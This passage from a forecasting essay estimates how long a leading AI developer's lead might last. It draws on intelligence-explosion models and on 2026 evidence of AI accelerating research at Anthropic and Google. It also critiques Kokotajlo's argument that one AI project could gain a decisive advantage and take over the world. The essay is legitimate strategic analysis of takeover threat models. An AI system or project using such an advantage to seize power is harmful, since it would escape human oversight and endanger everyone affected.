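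| Forecast | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three historical classes | 34% | 18.5% | 6% |
| With 20% on "unlike any precedent" | 37% | 22% | 8% |

The change is modest because the two outcomes partly offset each other. But if the advantage survived for three years, the probability that the leader pulls away would rise from 10% to about a third.

The weight given to this reference class should depend on whether the technology changes how advantages end, not on how impressive it is. The atomic bomb was an unprecedented weapon, yet assuming that the Soviets would take about as long as the Americans to build one gave a better forecast than most experts did. The feature of AI most likely to change how an advantage ends is that a model can help build its successor.

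### How many years of progress could fit into one

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how quickly AI would improve once it could do all the work of AI researchers. The paper starts with a system that can replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Better software then provides more research labour, which produces still better software.

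The model keeps computing power fixed. It assumes that software accounted for half of recent AI progress, so software must improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of overall progress in one year. The results depend on three uncertain inputs:

- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8-fold.
- The returns to further research, *r*, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below.
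- Software can become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limits. At recent rates, that is 6 to 16 years of progress.

Before software nears its limits, each doubling of its efficiency takes

2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

times as long as the previous doubling. Here *p* captures two drags on progress. Additional researchers working in parallel contribute less and less, and they still need computing power for experiments. If *p* is 0.5, an invented value, and *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last. If *r* is 0.6, each takes 26% longer.

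| Amount of AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it fits into 1 year | Chance that it fits into 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The one-year results are close to what the assumed initial speed-up would give by itself. Davidson and Houlden spread the probability of that speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a value above 6 has a probability of ln(32/6) / ln(16), or about 60%. A value above 20, enough for ten years of progress in one, has a probability of 17%. The feedback loop matters more for the four-month results, because even the largest initial speed-up can't fit ten years of progress into four months unless progress then accelerates.

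Their estimates assume that AI can fully automate the research and that people don't slow it down for safety checks or legal review. They describe the model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers. Other forecasters disagree in both directions. By a rough conversion, the *AI 2027* scenario fits six years of progress into eight months. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that the feedback loop would increase software efficiency by more than about tenfold.

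None of these figures measures how long an insider advantage lasts, because the model includes no competitor. If a rival followed exactly the same path four months later, its catch-up time would stay at four months. But on Davidson and Houlden's estimates, there would be about a 40% chance that the leader was at some point at least three years of ordinary progress ahead. The gap in capability would shrink again towards the end, as the leader's software neared its limits.

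The catch-up time shrinks if the rival speeds up at the same time as the leader, perhaps because both can buy similar AI researchers from a third company. The gap in capability then stays fixed while the rival covers it faster. A forecast of how long the lead lasts can therefore depend more on when rivals speed up than on how much the leader does.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed, partly because it comes from measurements of different things. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, though it found that AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved.

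That same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sounded less cautious. He told colleagues in a recorded discussion that the company's AI development was accelerating and that its models were beginning to help build their successors, according to 凤凰网's *布林谈Gemini 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, went further and said he considered such self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

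These statements may be compatible. Suppose AI performs a fraction *f* of the research work *s* times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If AI does a fifth of the work ten times as fast, research overall goes only 1.22 times as fast, and if it does half, 1.82 times. A company could rely heavily on AI and still see only a modest change in its pace. The statements also had different purposes, since a safety report is meant to assess whether a model has reached a dangerous level, while an executive giving an interview may want to sound ahead of competitors. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to say that the process runs without people.

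The best outside evidence concerns Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff working at the company for 11 weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with clear instructions.

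Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and that it saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

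METR's estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and analysis. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies'. A third possibility is that Anthropic really is accelerating more than its rivals.

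The third possibility would matter most for how long a lead lasts. Suppose the leader moves at twice the old pace and its closest rival at 1.4 times, and the leader starts four months of old-pace progress ahead. At first, the rival needs about three months to reach the leader's current level. A year later, the gap has grown to 11.2 months of old-pace progress, and the rival needs eight months to reach the level the leader has by then. If both had moved at twice the old pace, the rival would have needed two months throughout.

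Outsiders can't check which explanation is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it withheld confidential details that might help competitors move faster. That is a legitimate reason to redact, and it suggests Anthropic thinks it has research secrets worth protecting.

Public statements can also lag behind private estimates. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August said AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just below two but said the speedup had plausibly exceeded two already. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have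 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Some readers drew much stronger conclusions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has met its own definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, adds that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) extrapolates similarly. Both extrapolations depend on the acceleration continuing to compound, which one doubling of the pace can't establish. In Davidson and Houlden's terms, a large initial speed-up is compatible with an *r* below 1.

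Owen and Bye (2026) also provide direct evidence that models struggle to do AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, they asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper the models had never seen. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because METR studied people working with AI. The result is early and based on one technique, but it suggests that full automation, the main condition in Davidson and Houlden's scenario, had not been met by October.

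OpenAI's November study of its own research reports that coding agents are speeding up the work but perform unevenly. The think tank IFP concludes that there is good evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but that it is less well understood how much acceleration would follow. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a split among experts, some of whom expect rapid acceleration while others consider AI's use in research mundane.

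This evidence supports giving "unlike any precedent" substantial weight in the mixture. It doesn't yet justify assuming that the leader would pull away, because the public data can't show whether its rivals are speeding up equally.

### Kokotajlo's argument about short leads

Faster progress might also make a short lead more dangerous without making it last longer. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that one AI project could gain the ability to take over the world even if AI developed gradually and many projects took part.

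Kokotajlo began by accepting Paul Christiano's prediction that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He then claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a 30-year lead was once enough, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough when everything moves 10 to 100 times as fast.

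Kokotajlo argued that, contrary to the usual objection, a project can get ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Everyone can use published discoveries, so a project's lead depends on how many discoveries it keeps to itself. Suppose the leader makes 10 secret discoveries a month, the second project makes 9, and eight others make 8 each. The other nine projects make 73 a month between them, more than seven times the leader's total. But if they don't share, the leader is 12 discoveries ahead of the second project after a year, and the gap keeps growing.

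Kokotajlo claimed that leaks and spying would not speed up by anything like 10 to 100 times, because people and institutions would still be much the same. He also expected investors to keep funding a project that sold little. A leader could then keep its secrets for as long as companies do now, while making far more discoveries. He put the chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, though he said he wasn't very confident in the argument.

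In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo wrote that one of its key arguments was flawed. The weak point is the assumption that a lead will last as long in a faster world as it does now. Rivals can learn a secret through leaks and spies, but they can also make the same discovery themselves. If AI speeds up everyone's research, it speeds up rediscovery too.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let the leader produce *g* years' worth of old-pace progress each year, and let its secrets stop being exclusive at a rate *ℓ*, whether through leaks, theft or rediscovery. The stock of secret progress, *H*, changes at the rate

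d*H*/d*t* = *g* − *ℓH*

and settles at *H* = *g*/*ℓ*. A rival working at the same pace would need *H*/*g* = 1/*ℓ* years to reproduce it. In the invented example below, *ℓ* starts at 1 a year, of which rediscovery contributes 0.8 and leaks and theft 0.2.

| What speeds up tenfold | *g* | *ℓ* | Leader's gap, in years of old-pace progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
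| Progress only | 10 | 1 | 10 | 12 months |
| Progress and all forms of leakage | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 months |
| Progress and rediscovery, but not leaks or theft | 10 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 months |

If progress and leakage both speed up tenfold, the leader's capability lead does not grow, and the leader has a tenth of the time to use it. Even if we accept Kokotajlo's claim about human leaks in full, as in the last row, the gap grows by only about a fifth. His conclusion requires a case closer to the second row, in which the leader's research accelerates but rivals' ability to reproduce it does not.

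The second row is possible if only the leader has the best AI researchers. Even then, a large gap takes time to build. In this example, a leader that starts with one year's worth of secret progress would be 4.5 years ahead after six months and 6.7 after a year. At ten times the old pace, its lead would never reach the 30 years in Kokotajlo's historical comparison.

His scenario also has an arithmetic problem. In it, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which the essay equates with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. At the assumed speeds, six months equals 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for a six-month lead to reach the 30-year threshold.

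The threshold is uncertain. Kokotajlo said he wasn't a historian, and a lead in general technology may not translate into the power to conquer. He also noted that England tried and failed to stop its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, though he thought an AI project could keep secrets better than a whole economy. But he was right that having many developers doesn't guarantee they will stay close together, because a leader that keeps its own discoveries secret and uses everyone else's doesn't have to out-invent the world.

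### Observations that should change the weights

Forecasters can update on more than whether the advantage has survived. Some of the observations below would be reasons to change a reference class's weight in the mixture, and others would be reasons to change its hazard.

| Observation | How to revise the forecast | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use new models for longer before release, or developers never release them | More weight on hidden secrets | Developers seldom say when staff first used a model |
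| Fewer developers are close to the leader | A lower hazard for recent AI catch-up, and more weight on weapons | One well-funded entrant could reverse the change |
| Developers tighten security or tell fewer employees about new methods | More weight on hidden secrets | Security doesn't stop rivals' own research |
| One developer's progress speeds up much more than its rivals' | More weight on "unlike any precedent", especially on the leader pulling away | Differences in how companies tune models for tests could look the same |
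| Rivals keep matching new capabilities within weeks | More weight on recent AI catch-up | They may be matching only the leader's public models |

The gap between internal and public models is the most useful of these to track and among the hardest to measure. Brin said in the October discussion that by the time people saw the video about Argon's launch, Google was already several models ahead. That would be an important signal if outsiders could date and test those models, but several models might represent only a few weeks of work. Independent evaluators with access to internal models could provide better evidence if developers let them publish a comparable figure each time.

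A change in the number of rivals is easier to include in the calculation. If the number of equally capable rivals working independently falls from four to two, the combined hazard halves. The median for recent AI catch-up then rises from four months to eight, even if the forecaster keeps the same weights.

To update the weights, the forecaster can estimate how much more likely an observation would be if the advantage belonged to a slow class than if it belonged to one of the others. In the first mixture, the odds of a slow class (weapons or hidden secrets) are 0.3 to 0.7. If an observation is twice as likely under the slow classes, the odds double to 0.6 to 0.7, and the combined weight of those classes rises from 30% to 46%. The chance of the advantage lasting three years then rises from 18.5% to about 28%.

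Counting related observations separately can make this kind of update much too large. A government that took control of the leading AI project might tighten the project's security, merge it with rivals and end public releases, all within a month. A forecaster who treated those changes as three independent signals, each doubling the odds, would raise the three-year chance to 47%. If the changes all follow from the takeover, the forecaster should update only once, on the takeover.
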